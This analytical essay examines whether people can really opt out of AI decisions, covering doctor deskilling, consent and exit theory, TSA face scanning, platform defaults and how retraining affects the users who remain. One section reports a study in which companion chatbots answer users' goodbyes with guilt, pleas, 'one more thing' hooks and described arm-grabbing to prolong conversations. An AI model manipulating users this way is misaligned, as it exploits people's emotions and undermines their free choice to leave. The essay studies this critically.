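Doctors who leave the work to an AI may lose the skill to do it themselves. Sánchez includes one study that measured this directly, following 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, through 1,443 procedures without AI. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4%.

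*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute the finding. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. Evidence from earlier technologies also mostly contradicts the finding.

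A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. These results are only partly reassuring, because the experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and they used it for only months. The margin of error also allows for a fall in their rate to about 23%.

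Laboratory experiments have found quicker losses, though in people doing short tasks rather than in professionals. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 participants. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout, who solved 89%. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help also did worse after it ended, although they may have been the ones who struggled. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an assistant that guides people without giving them answers can prevent the loss, but researchers have not yet shown that it leaves people better than if they had never used AI.

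The ten-point fall in the treatment example is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens over a career. It could also happen without any individual doctor getting worse, if older doctors retire and younger ones never learned to plan a treatment unaided.

Keeping doctors in practice can also harm patients. Suppose the hospital, once its AI reaches a 95% success rate, makes doctors plan 200 of every 1,000 treatments by themselves. Those patients have a 75% chance of success instead of 95%, so 40 more treatments fail to preserve a fallback that most of the 200 may never have wanted. It would be better for the doctor to write down a plan before seeing the AI's and then compare the two. This takes more of the doctor's time, but the patient can still have the AI's plan. Sánchez recommends a similar habit, but doesn't claim that anyone has shown it protects skill.

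A fallback can also close because too few people use it. If a staffed bank counter costs $200,000 a year to run and 20,000 customers use it, it costs $10 per customer. Once all but 1,000 have moved to an app, it costs $200 per customer, and the bank has a good commercial reason to close it.

*Digital Coercion?* (Nieborak, 2025) argues that the choice to opt out of digital finance in Europe is becoming largely nominal. Nobody has a legal duty to use digital finance, but people need it to get a loan, prove their identity or confirm a transfer, and anyone who refuses risks losing access to money. EU financial rules meant to protect customers often add to the pressure because they assume digital access. Nieborak wants lawmakers to consider a right to opt out of digital services, with human decisions on important matters, and admits that many readers will think this science fiction. The paper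 analyses legislation and does not count branch closures, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed.

### Does staying prove consent?

Decision-makers often treat staying as agreement. In the classic argument for this, John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by travelling freely on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. Locke added that someone who has consented only in this way may give up their land and join another commonwealth. Website operators use similar reasoning when they say that continued use counts as agreement to new terms.

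David Hume's essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume wrote that saying such a person consents by staying is like saying that a man on a ship consents to the captain's authority by remaining aboard, though he was carried on asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

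Like the man on the ship, who never chose to board and cannot safely leave, a patient whose hospital brings in an AI halfway through her treatment did not choose the arrangement. Whether she can leave depends on the gap between the AI and the doctors she would have instead. If refusing the AI loses her 5 points and takes two minutes, her staying is some evidence that she doesn't much mind it. If refusing loses her 30 points, her staying shows only that she minds the AI less than she would mind that loss. The hospital could also get her to stay by neglecting its doctors, which would widen the gap.

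High stakes alone don't cancel consent, however. A patient who agrees to the only operation that can save her life has still consented to it, because the surgeon didn't cause her illness and is offering her a real benefit. Similarly, a patient who accepts the AI's plan because it works 95% of the time has consented to that plan, but not necessarily to everything that comes with it. If the hospital also sells her records, the fact that she stayed for the treatment doesn't show that she agreed to the sale.

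### Is the right to leave enough?

Political philosophers have long argued over whether a right to leave is enough to protect people in strict religious and cultural communities. Chandran Kukathas thinks it is, as Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*. Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another, where the state should not reform the ones it finds illiberal. Each person's only fundamental right is the right to leave, which holds whether or not the community recognises it. On this view, a high cost makes leaving hard but does not make the person less free to leave.

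Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Girls in some patriarchal groups get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn from childhood to defer. They have the same right to leave as the men but far less chance of using it. Fagan agrees that theorists have wrongly assumed that people are roughly equally able to leave, and argues that for some women the option effectively doesn't exist.

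The treatment example partly supports both Kukathas and Okin. When the AI improves, what a patient loses by refusing it rises from 5 points to 20. Kukathas seems right that a large loss isn't enough to take away her freedom, because otherwise engineers would make her less free by building a better machine. Okin's objection is stronger once the doctors lose their skill, because the institution the patient might want to refuse has then eroded the skill she would need to rely on if she refused.

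Reliance on AI may weaken a person's ability to manage without it, as well as weakening the fallback. Someone whose AI delegate has run her finances for 20 years would find it hard to take them over, and perhaps harder to notice that she should. Participants in the reading experiment became less accurate and quicker to give up, which may be how this could begin. But they were tested minutes after the AI was taken away, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last.

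The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much of modern life, offer an unusually generous way out. At 16, their children get a year or more free of church rules, when they can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock and roll. They choose whether to accept baptism only after this period, and the church requires their express consent. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, still regards exit as a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate such a group. He argues that those who put toleration first greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, while those who put autonomy first don't see how much intervention it would take to provide one.

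A hospital could copy the Amish and let patients try its human service for a month before they decide whether to opt out. The trial would help them learn what the service is like, but it would not give them the money or time they need to rely on it permanently.

### Exit costs as a measure of power

High exit costs matter even to people who are happy to stay. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Lovett measures this dependence by what the weaker party would lose by leaving, and leaving need not be impossible, only unreasonably costly. (In the game between citizen and ruler, dependence meant the reverse, how much the ruler would lose.)

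The treatment example illustrates Lovett's idea with numbers. Suppose the hospital can save money by running a cheaper, less reliable version of its AI, and patients care only about success. At the start, it can let the AI's success rate fall from 80% to just above the doctors' 75% without giving patients a reason to leave. Once the AI has reached 95% and the doctors have fallen to 65%, it can let the AI's rate fall by nearly 30 points. The hospital may never do this, but patients can't prevent it by threatening to leave.

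Lovett's definition suggests two ways to protect people who find it costly to leave: lower that cost, or make the power over them less arbitrary. For workers, Lovett supports an unconditional basic income, which would let them walk away from a bad employer. But no payment can close the gap between a very good AI and the care patients would get without it. Limits on the hospital would protect these patients better, such as a duty to publish its success rates and an outside body that can order it to restore the better version of the AI. These limits become more important as the AI improves, because patients' threat to leave becomes weaker.

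*Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that people can be dominated even when they can easily leave. In its account, capitalists dominate workers who can easily quit any particular firm, and even workers whose basic income would let them give up employment altogether. The point about firms also applies to AI, because a patient gains nothing by moving between hospitals that license the same model, however easy the move. She needs to know how hard it would be to reach a decision-maker that might decide differently.

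### A test for a real opt-out

Anyone can check an opt-out by following one person through it, preferably someone with little money and no spare time.

1. Does she learn that an AI will decide, and how to refuse, before the decision takes effect? If she finds out later, she can only complain.
2. Can she refuse about as easily as she can accept, and without giving reasons?
3. Is there another decider that can reach its own conclusion without the AI? Ask when it last did so.
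4. Will its answer arrive while she can still use it, at a price she can pay?
5. Would any of her costs disappear if the decision-maker didn't mind her refusing? Those are penalties, and it should remove them.
6. How much worse is the fallback, and has it got worse since the AI arrived? If only the AI has changed, she is passing up an improvement. If the fallback has declined, she is losing something she used to have.
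7. How many of the people who would prefer the fallback actually get it? Low use alone doesn't show that people are content. If 10% of patients tell a survey that they want a doctor and 1% see one, something is stopping the rest.

The Californian apartment applicant can easily opt out, but she has no guarantee that a human will decide promptly or ignore the software's score. If she has to leave her current home at the end of the month, her opt-out is probably nominal.

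## What happens when people try to opt out

Face scanning at American airports should be one of the easiest uses of AI to refuse. At Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints, a camera photographs the traveller, and software compares the photo with the one on her identity document. If she declines, an officer compares her face with the document instead. According to TSA policy, this takes no longer and she keeps her place in the queue.

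The software only checks who she is. It doesn't weigh her interests or decide anything for her, so declining it is much simpler than refusing an AI delegate's decision about a loan or an operation. The person who can check her identity instead is already at the desk and needs no rare skill. If people have trouble opting out here, they will probably have more trouble when the alternative is waiting three months for a doctor.

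### Reports from the checkpoint

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) examines travellers' accounts for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI. The main analysis covers 420 reports from 91 airports, on flights between March 2024, when TSA considered the programme fully operational, and early June 2025. It excludes border control and boarding gates.

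The travellers who sent reports to the campaign found the form on the group's website, on social media or in newsletters, so they are not a random sample. Those who had a bad experience had more reason to write in, so the reports probably overstate how often refusing goes badly. The reports probably also understate how many travellers don't know they can refuse, because the same campaign was telling people that they could.

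Almost all contributors (99%) said that nobody had told them aloud that they could refuse. More of them, 44.5%, saw a sign that mentioned the right to opt out, but 90 of those 187 people said they had received no clear information about the programme. A traveller in San Francisco described a sheet of letter-size paper that people could read only when they were right in front of the scanner.

Of the 411 contributors who said whether they had asked to opt out, 237 had. Opting out worked for 195 and failed for 29, and the other 13 couldn't tell. The success rate is fairly good, but these travellers knew the rule and were willing to raise it with an officer. Across all the reports, 29 people said an officer had told them it was too late to opt out, and 23 said an officer had given them false information, for example that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list.

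The other 174 did not ask, and most of them gave a reason:

| Why they didn't ask to opt out | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Didn't know they could | 83 |
| The camera scanned them before they had a chance | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable asking, or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Gave none of these reasons | 8 |

A count of refusals at the checkpoint would have made all 174 travellers look willing, but at most eight of them seem to have been. However, a random sample of travellers would surely include many more people who didn't mind.

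Of the 192 contributors who described how officers had treated them, 130 described negative treatment and 64 described respectful treatment, with two people describing both. The 67% who described negative treatment are a share of those who chose to write about it, and people write about rudeness more readily than about ordinary courtesy, so the figure can't be read as the share of all refusers whom officers treated badly.

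Two accounts from the same Las Vegas airport in March 2025 show how much depended on the officer. One traveller asked to opt out, and the officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." Another waited while an officer roped off the lane, took the documents away for five minutes and then studied them for five more. That officer suggested allowing the photo next time. Under TSA policy, opting out should not delay travellers. In all, however, 27 people reported that officers had set them aside for extra checks after they opted out, and for one of them the delay contributed to a missed flight.

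Refusing didn't always keep people off camera. Ten contributors noticed that cameras pointed at the queue and could catch their faces in the background of other travellers' photos.

### How many travellers refuse?

About 58% of the contributors who answered the question had asked to opt out, but this figure is almost useless for estimating how many travellers in general do so, because those who ask may be more likely to send in a report. If one traveller in 100 asked to opt out, and one in ten of them sent in a report, compared with one in 1,000 other travellers, then 10,000 travellers would produce about ten reports from each group. Half the reports would come from people who had asked to opt out, even though they made up only 1% of travellers.

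The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the US executive branch, also published a report on the programme in May 2025. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, the staff found 97 complaints to TSA that mentioned facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects, so roughly one in 6,000 mentioned facial recognition. But TSA's complaint system has no category for facial recognition, and the staff thought the low number reflected the difficulty of reporting a concern.

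Neither the 58% nor the 97 complaints can be used as a refusal rate. To calculate one, TSA would need officers to record every refusal, then divide the total by the number of travellers who reached a working camera. The rate would be most useful if broken down by lane. If 3% of travellers refused in one lane and 0.3% in the next, the difference would probably come from the signs or the officers, since much the same people use both lanes.

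The board's report helps explain why people refuse. The software wrongly failed to match 0.21% of West African travellers' faces to their documents, the highest rate of any group. The average across groups was about 0.2%. A traveller whom the software fails to recognise may have to try again or have an officer check her documents, and people who refuse the software are asking for an officer's check anyway. Fear of a mistake is therefore a weak reason to refuse this system. Among the contributors, 38 mentioned the technology's accuracy, while 141 raised general concerns about privacy, which a more accurate algorithm would do little to address.

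The board's staff recommend keeping the programme voluntary. Buolamwini and colleagues want TSA to halt it, and want any future version that Congress approves to scan only people who have agreed beforehand, because "Opt-out does not work". That claim is too strong, since opting out worked for 195 people, but it better describes the experience of the 131 who didn't know about the choice or never got the chance to make it. Requiring agreement first would protect people like them even if they didn't know they could refuse. A smaller change would be to have officers ask every traveller which check they prefer. Only four contributors reported that an officer had asked for their consent.

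### When a chatbot answers the goodbye

An AI system can also discourage people from leaving without an officer's help. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners.

Researchers tested six popular chatbot apps. They used another AI model, GPT-4o, to simulate users who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer. In a few, the chatbot described physically holding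 the user back.

The sixth app, Flourish, made no such appeals. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a friendly chatbot can let people leave. It is weaker evidence that the business model makes the difference, because it was the only app of its kind in the comparison.

An experiment with 1,161 adults then tested whether the appeals work. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. A button for ending the conversation then appeared.

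| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A protest that the user hasn't given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
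| A promise of "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

When the chatbot promised one more thing, people stayed out of curiosity, and anger helped to explain why they sent more messages after every kind of appeal. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. Even when the chatbot described grabbing their arm, more than 40% of those who replied were courteous, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

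These delays are short, and the participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, not because they had tired of the chatbot. The experiment still shows that an AI can interfere just as a person tries to leave, even while the exit button stays in plain view, so an auditor who looked only at the button would find nothing wrong. It doesn't show that emotional appeals keep customers for months, and in a further experiment such appeals made people more inclined to drop the app.

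An AI delegate could pressure someone who refuses a decision much as an AI companion pressures a user who tries to end a chat, although the two situations differ. The most effective reply, hinting at information the user has not heard, would also be the hardest to prohibit, because a delegate may have a real danger to warn about. The companion's reply was manipulative because it withheld the information to keep the user there. A delegate could avoid this by confirming the refusal and giving the warning in the same message, so the person does not have to stay to hear it.

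### A feed that forgot the choice

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning one that doesn't select posts using what the company has learned about the user. Facebook and Instagram had such a feed, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it was not prominently displayed and that the app returned to the profiled feed after the user closed it. Users therefore had to opt out again when they reopened the app. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that moving between sections of the app could also undo the choice. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* reports that people who chose the other feed lost direct access to features such as private messages.

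The accounting firm EY audited this option on Facebook and Instagram and found it "directly and easily accessible", according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the Act. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about several parts of both apps. The auditors had checked whether the option was there, while the court considered what it was like to use every day. The court held that making people choose "again and again" wore them out and infringed their autonomy.

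The court ordered Meta, which owns both apps, to remember Dutch users' choices. Meta changed the apps in January 2026, but about 4% of users still had the old version in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order that month (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The number of people who use these feeds is harder to establish. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, invited bids for research on how often users switch. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the extra control at all. A figure from before the change couldn't have settled that, because anyone who chose the unprofiled feed and gave up within days would have been counted as preferring profiling.

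The Dutch order has made a better test possible. Meta now runs one design in the Netherlands and another in the rest of the EU, under the same law. If Dutch users stay on the unprofiled feed much more often than Belgian users do, the old design was keeping people from using it. If hardly anyone in either country uses it, most people probably prefer the profiled feed or don't care. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because news of the court case will have made some Dutch users aware of the option.

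### What people get if they do nothing

Most people leave most settings alone, so the share who opt out depends heavily on the default. Some of the clearest figures come from lawsuits in the United States over social media and children's health. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) presents data from January 2024 to January 2025 on TikTok's tools for limiting screen time. TikTok had turned one of these tools on for everybody in 2023 and left others for users to find.

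| TikTok tool | Setting if the user does nothing | Share of users with the tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time-limit reminder | On | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminder | Off | 0.7–1.8% |

The figures come from the plaintiffs' experts, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. The tools also do different things, which may explain some of the gap. Switching off a reminder is also not the same as refusing an AI's decision. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points or more is too large to be explained by users suddenly disliking sleep reminders.

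The high figure counts people who ignore a reminder as having adopted it, so it isn't evidence of enthusiasm. TikTok also had videos that urged users to take a break, but an internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them. According to Chapman and Steinberg, the company's leadership would not accept tools that cut heavy users' time on the app by more than 5%, which is 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spends four hours on it.

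If refusal were the default, a human would decide unless the person asked for the AI. This protects people who never read the notice, but it also exposes them to human mistakes. At the airport they would lose very little, because an officer can check a document nearly as well as the software can. In a hospital whose AI is much better than its doctors, the same default would harm many patients who had no objection to the AI. Asking everyone which they prefer avoids both problems, but it requires a short conversation with each person. It is most worthwhile when the decision is serious and people are likely to disagree about it.

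News coverage can partly substitute for notifying people that they can opt out. In England, patients can register a national data opt-out, which stops the health service from using confidential information about them for research and planning. In August 2021 the *Observer* newspaper reported that more than a million people had opted out in a single month, after publicity about a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. The form had already been available for three years, so many of them had presumably not heard of it before, though some may have objected only to the new plan. About one patient in 20 now has an opt-out. Opting out does not affect a patient's own treatment, and uptake would probably be lower if it meant a longer wait.

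### Choosing when the choice is free

Experiments can remove most of these obstacles by asking people to choose between a human and an AI. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which American patients made this choice for an imaginary illness. About 53% chose the human specialist and 47% the AI clinic. More people chose the AI when their own doctor told them it was more accurate, so a good part of the preference for humans was open to persuasion. In the experiment with American job seekers described earlier, the option to have a human from the start also made a hiring system more attractive.

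In both experiments, all participants knew they had a choice and could make it without queuing, paying or annoying an official, so their answers show roughly what people would prefer if refusing were this easy. The answers may overstate the preference for a human, because people can state one on a questionnaire without having to act on it. Attitudes may also have changed as AI has become more capable and familiar.

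### What low uptake shows

Satisfaction, ignorance and high costs can all produce the same low uptake. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 ask for a human. All three of these hospitals would report the same 2%:

| Hospital | Would prefer a human | Of those, know they can ask | Of those, can afford the trouble | Ask for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are content | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Patients don't know | 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
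| Refusing costs too much | 400 | 400 | 20 | 20 |

At the first hospital, nobody who wants a human goes without one. At each of the others, 380 people do.

The TikTok figures offer a rough way to separate the explanations. The company found that 37% of users knew about its screen-time tools. Between 20% and 59% said they wanted more of them, depending on the expert report. If knowing and wanting were unrelated, between 7% and 22% of users would have both known about the tools and wanted more. For each tool that users had to switch on themselves, fewer than 2% used it, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Effort probably explains some of the remaining gap, since one expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Some of it is probably also because people often don't get round to doing what they say in surveys they want to do.

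An operator could run an experiment to find out why people don't opt out. It could tell one randomly chosen group, clearly and in good time, that they may refuse, make refusing quicker and cheaper for a second group, and do both for a third. If refusals jump in the first group, people hadn't known they could refuse. If they jump only in the third, people had faced both obstacles, and removing one was not enough. If they barely move in any group, most people are probably content, provided the human alternative is good enough to be worth asking for.

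TSA could run the simplest version of this test in a week by having officers in some lanes ask each traveller to choose between the camera and a manual check. If only 1% chose the manual check even when asked, the agency could fairly say that travellers don't mind the cameras.

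## How departures affect the people who stay

People who leave a declining service can make it worse for those who stay. In Hirschman's best-known example, the parents who care most about education are the first to notice that a public school is getting worse, and those who can afford it move their children to private schools. Like the Nigerian shippers who switched to lorries, these parents would have fought hardest for improvement if they had stayed. Their departure might push administrators to act, but Hirschman expected the loss of their voice to do much more harm, as The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains. Officials might even welcome getting fewer complaints.

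A price rise first drives away the customers who value a product least, but a fall in quality may first drive away those who value it most, if they can buy something better for more money.

Barry pointed out that people can leave and still speak. Dowding and John's *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* distinguishes complaining from voting and collective action, and switching to a private provider from moving house. A mother who moves her child to a private school no longer has reason to complain to the old school's head teacher, but she can still vote in local elections. She may not vote to spend more on a school her child no longer attends.

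The effect also depends on who leaves. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some white parents in the American South wanted segregated schools. In *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Magness suggests that vouchers might have drawn the most racist parents out of the public schools. Those schools would then have lost some of the loudest opponents of integration, and the children who stayed might have been better off.

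### Paying for a human

When people can opt out of an AI's decisions, those who would report its faults can leave. Suppose a clinic's software renews prescriptions for 1,000 patients, and 50 of them would notice and report that it keeps missing dangerous combinations of drugs. The clinic investigates any fault that at least 30 people report. A human doctor then becomes available for $100 a visit, and 30 of the 50 switch. The clinic now gets 20 complaints and doesn't investigate, so the 970 patients who stayed still face the fault.

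This result holds only if the people who can pay are also the ones who notice faults. If the 30 who switched were a random sample of patients, only one or two would have been among the 50, and the clinic would still have received plenty of complaints. In practice, the two groups probably overlap a good deal, because education helps people both earn more and spot mistakes.

There is little direct evidence so far that wealthier people are paying to avoid AI decisions, although the conditions for it exist. In Utah, a patient can pay $4 for an automated prescription renewal or considerably more to see a doctor. But some people who use the software might otherwise have gone without a renewal, so the cheaper service may have helped them without replacing a doctor's visit.

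AI could also become the premium service. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that, according to a study of card payments by 174 million consumers, about 2.9% of Americans were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026. These people are spending money to get more AI. If AI becomes the better decision-maker, the people left behind may be those who can get only an overworked human.

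### Systems that learn from whoever remains

When a system learns from its users, departures can also make its decisions less accurate. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this process. In each round, some users of a system, such as speech recognition software, leave because of its errors. Newcomers join, and the company retrains the system on its current users. In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves equals the group's error rate.

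Suppose a system has 1,000 users and no new users join. It makes errors for 10% of the 900 users in the majority and 30% of the 100 in a minority, such as people with an unusual accent.

| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After one round | 810 | 70 | 8.0% |
| After two rounds | 729 | 49 | 6.3% |

The minority's share has fallen by more than a third before retraining has raised its error rate. Standard training minimises the average error across all users, so a group has less influence on the result as it shrinks. If retraining now raises the minority's error rate to 40%, only 29 of its members will remain after the next round, or about 4% of all users.

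Newcomers slow this decline but may not stop it. Suppose 90 majority users and 10 minority users join in each round, and the error rates stay at 10% and 30%. The majority remains at 900, because it gains as many people as it loses. The minority shrinks to about 33 members, at which point the 10 who join each round replace the 10 who leave. It then makes up 10% of the newcomers but less than 4% of the users the system learns from.

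Groups can become unequal even if the system treats them equally at first. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a system that started out about equally accurate for two groups of the same size, each gaining 1,000 newcomers a round. Chance differences left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

Another of their examples shows why. Half the users want a system to produce 1 and half want −1, but it must give everyone the same number. Each user's error is the squared distance between the number she wants and the one she gets. The average, 0, is equally bad for both groups. If the share who want 1 rises to 51%, retraining moves the number to 0.02, which suits the larger group slightly better, so fewer of its members leave. Under the rule for leaving that the researchers chose, the gap between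 the groups then grows by about a tenth each round, even though equal numbers of each keep joining. Groups that start equal are more likely to stay equal if people tolerate errors well, or if the system can serve one group better without serving the other worse.

The researchers also tested the idea with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions, and collected 1,000 responses from online workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated the software and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used these answers to simulate who would leave over time.

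Half the versions used a different training method, *distributionally robust optimization*, which ignores errors below a certain size and gives extra weight to the largest ones. This protects badly served users even if the company doesn't know which group they belong to. In the simulation, it raised median satisfaction with the software for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of its users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Users of the other dialect became only slightly less satisfied. But the workers were copying tweets that the researchers had assigned, and nobody observed them leaving.

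Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people with the largest errors may not belong to groups that have historically suffered discrimination, and someone could sabotage the system by supplying strange data that looks like a neglected minority's.

As a simpler precaution, a company could keep older data or pay people who have left to test the new version. It would then still know how badly the system served those who left, which it could not learn from its remaining customers.

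Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that, under fairly broad conditions, once a group's share of users starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking. This can happen even if the system follows a common fairness rule, such as approving the same proportion of each group. To prevent it, the rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave. Equal approval rates might retain loan applicants if rejection drives them away, but they would do little to retain patients who leave because of wrong diagnoses.

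### When there are several systems to choose from

In these models, people who leave disappear. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) lets them move to another system instead. Each group shifts towards the system that makes the fewest errors for it, and each system retrains on the users it has. The researchers proved that the total error across all users never rises from one round to the next. Usually, the only stable outcome is for each group to settle on a single system, which specialises in serving the groups that chose it.

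A simplified version of one of their examples shows how much this can help and how it can go wrong. In it, the best setting of a system is 0 for 450 people, 1 for another 450, and 5 for the remaining 100. Each system uses the average of its users' best settings, and a person's error is again the squared distance between her system's setting and her own best setting.

| Arrangement | Error for people at 0 | Error for people at 1 | Error for people at 5 | Average error |
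|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system for everybody | 0.90 | 0.00 | 16.4 | 2.05 |
| Two systems, with 1 and 5 sharing | 0 | 0.53 | 10.7 | 1.31 |
| Two systems, with 0 and 1 sharing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |

A second system reduces the average error in both cases, but people can get stuck in the worse arrangement. When the people at 1 share a system with those at 5, their error is 0.53, and moving to the other system would raise it to 1. The people at 5 would do even worse by moving. So nobody wants to switch, even though the average error is almost six times what it could be.

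More competition doesn't help every group. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues kept adding systems until there was one for each group. The total error fell, but some groups had larger errors after a new system arrived. A very small minority can be served badly even in the arrangement with the lowest total error, because its errors barely affect the total.

Sorting can also separate people in undesirable ways. The researchers used California census data to simulate three systems that predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and the groups ended up divided among the systems. This may not matter much for commuting apps, but if the systems were clinics or schools, the better predictions would come with racial segregation.

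Consumer chatbots provide a partial test. According to Lisa, the four major providers in the card-payment study kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year, and switching rose sharply around major model releases. People therefore seem to move in response to quality, as Dean and colleagues assume. But consumers increasingly regarded the services as close substitutes, which would be surprising if each had specialised in a different group.

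*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found more signs of sorting. Users were similarly satisfied with the leading services but chose them for different reasons. Claude scored highest for technical tasks, ChatGPT for learning and communication, and Gemini for creating content. Some of these differences were small, and on technical tasks Claude had a statistically clear lead over Gemini but not over ChatGPT. The theory depends on services becoming better at something because of who uses them, and neither the card data nor the survey shows whether any did.

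### Withholding data

Users can also try to exploit a system's need for data through a *data strike*, in which they withhold or delete data so that a company has less of it to train and run its systems. They don't have to stop using the service. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Amazon customers who keep buying products but stop rating them.

Small data strikes usually achieve little, because each additional piece of data improves a system less than the one before. Suppose the part of a system's error that more data could remove is proportional to one divided by the square root of the number of users. That part rises by only about 0.5% if 1% of users withdraw their data, and by 41% if half of them do. Real systems follow different curves, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can generally ignore a few thousand strikers.

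A strike focused on one kind of data can do more damage, but it may harm the wrong people. Suppose 10,000 of a system's million users speak a particular dialect, and half of them strike because the system understands them badly. The company loses only 0.5% of its data. But if the system learns the dialect only from its speakers, it loses half its data on that dialect, and on the same curve the avoidable error for the dialect rises by 41%. The 5,000 speakers who didn't strike now get a worse service, while most other users notice nothing. Vincent and colleagues warn that a data strike nearly always affects the strikers most, but as this example shows, it can also harm people who resemble them.

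Timing matters because deleting a user's data affects a system only when the company retrains it without that data. If the company retrains once a year, a month-long strike may make almost no difference. A company may also keep a model that it trained on data its users have since deleted, which Vincent and colleagues call *data laundering*. Regulators can prevent this. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

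Many people who leave a service don't delete their accounts or data. Vincent and colleagues cite a study of the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who removed the app tried to do either. Language models also learn from public text, including Wikipedia and Reddit, so a person who closes her chatbot account may still be contributing to their training through what she has written elsewhere.

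People who withdraw their data from a large company may achieve more by giving it to a small competitor, because a few users' data helps the small company much more than losing it hurts the large one. Vincent and colleagues report that if about 20% of a system's users contributed their data to a rival, the rival could reach around 80% of the best performance it could achieve with everyone's data. A stronger rival also helps the people who stay, because they have a better alternative if they later decide to leave. But the rival may still lack the money to compete.

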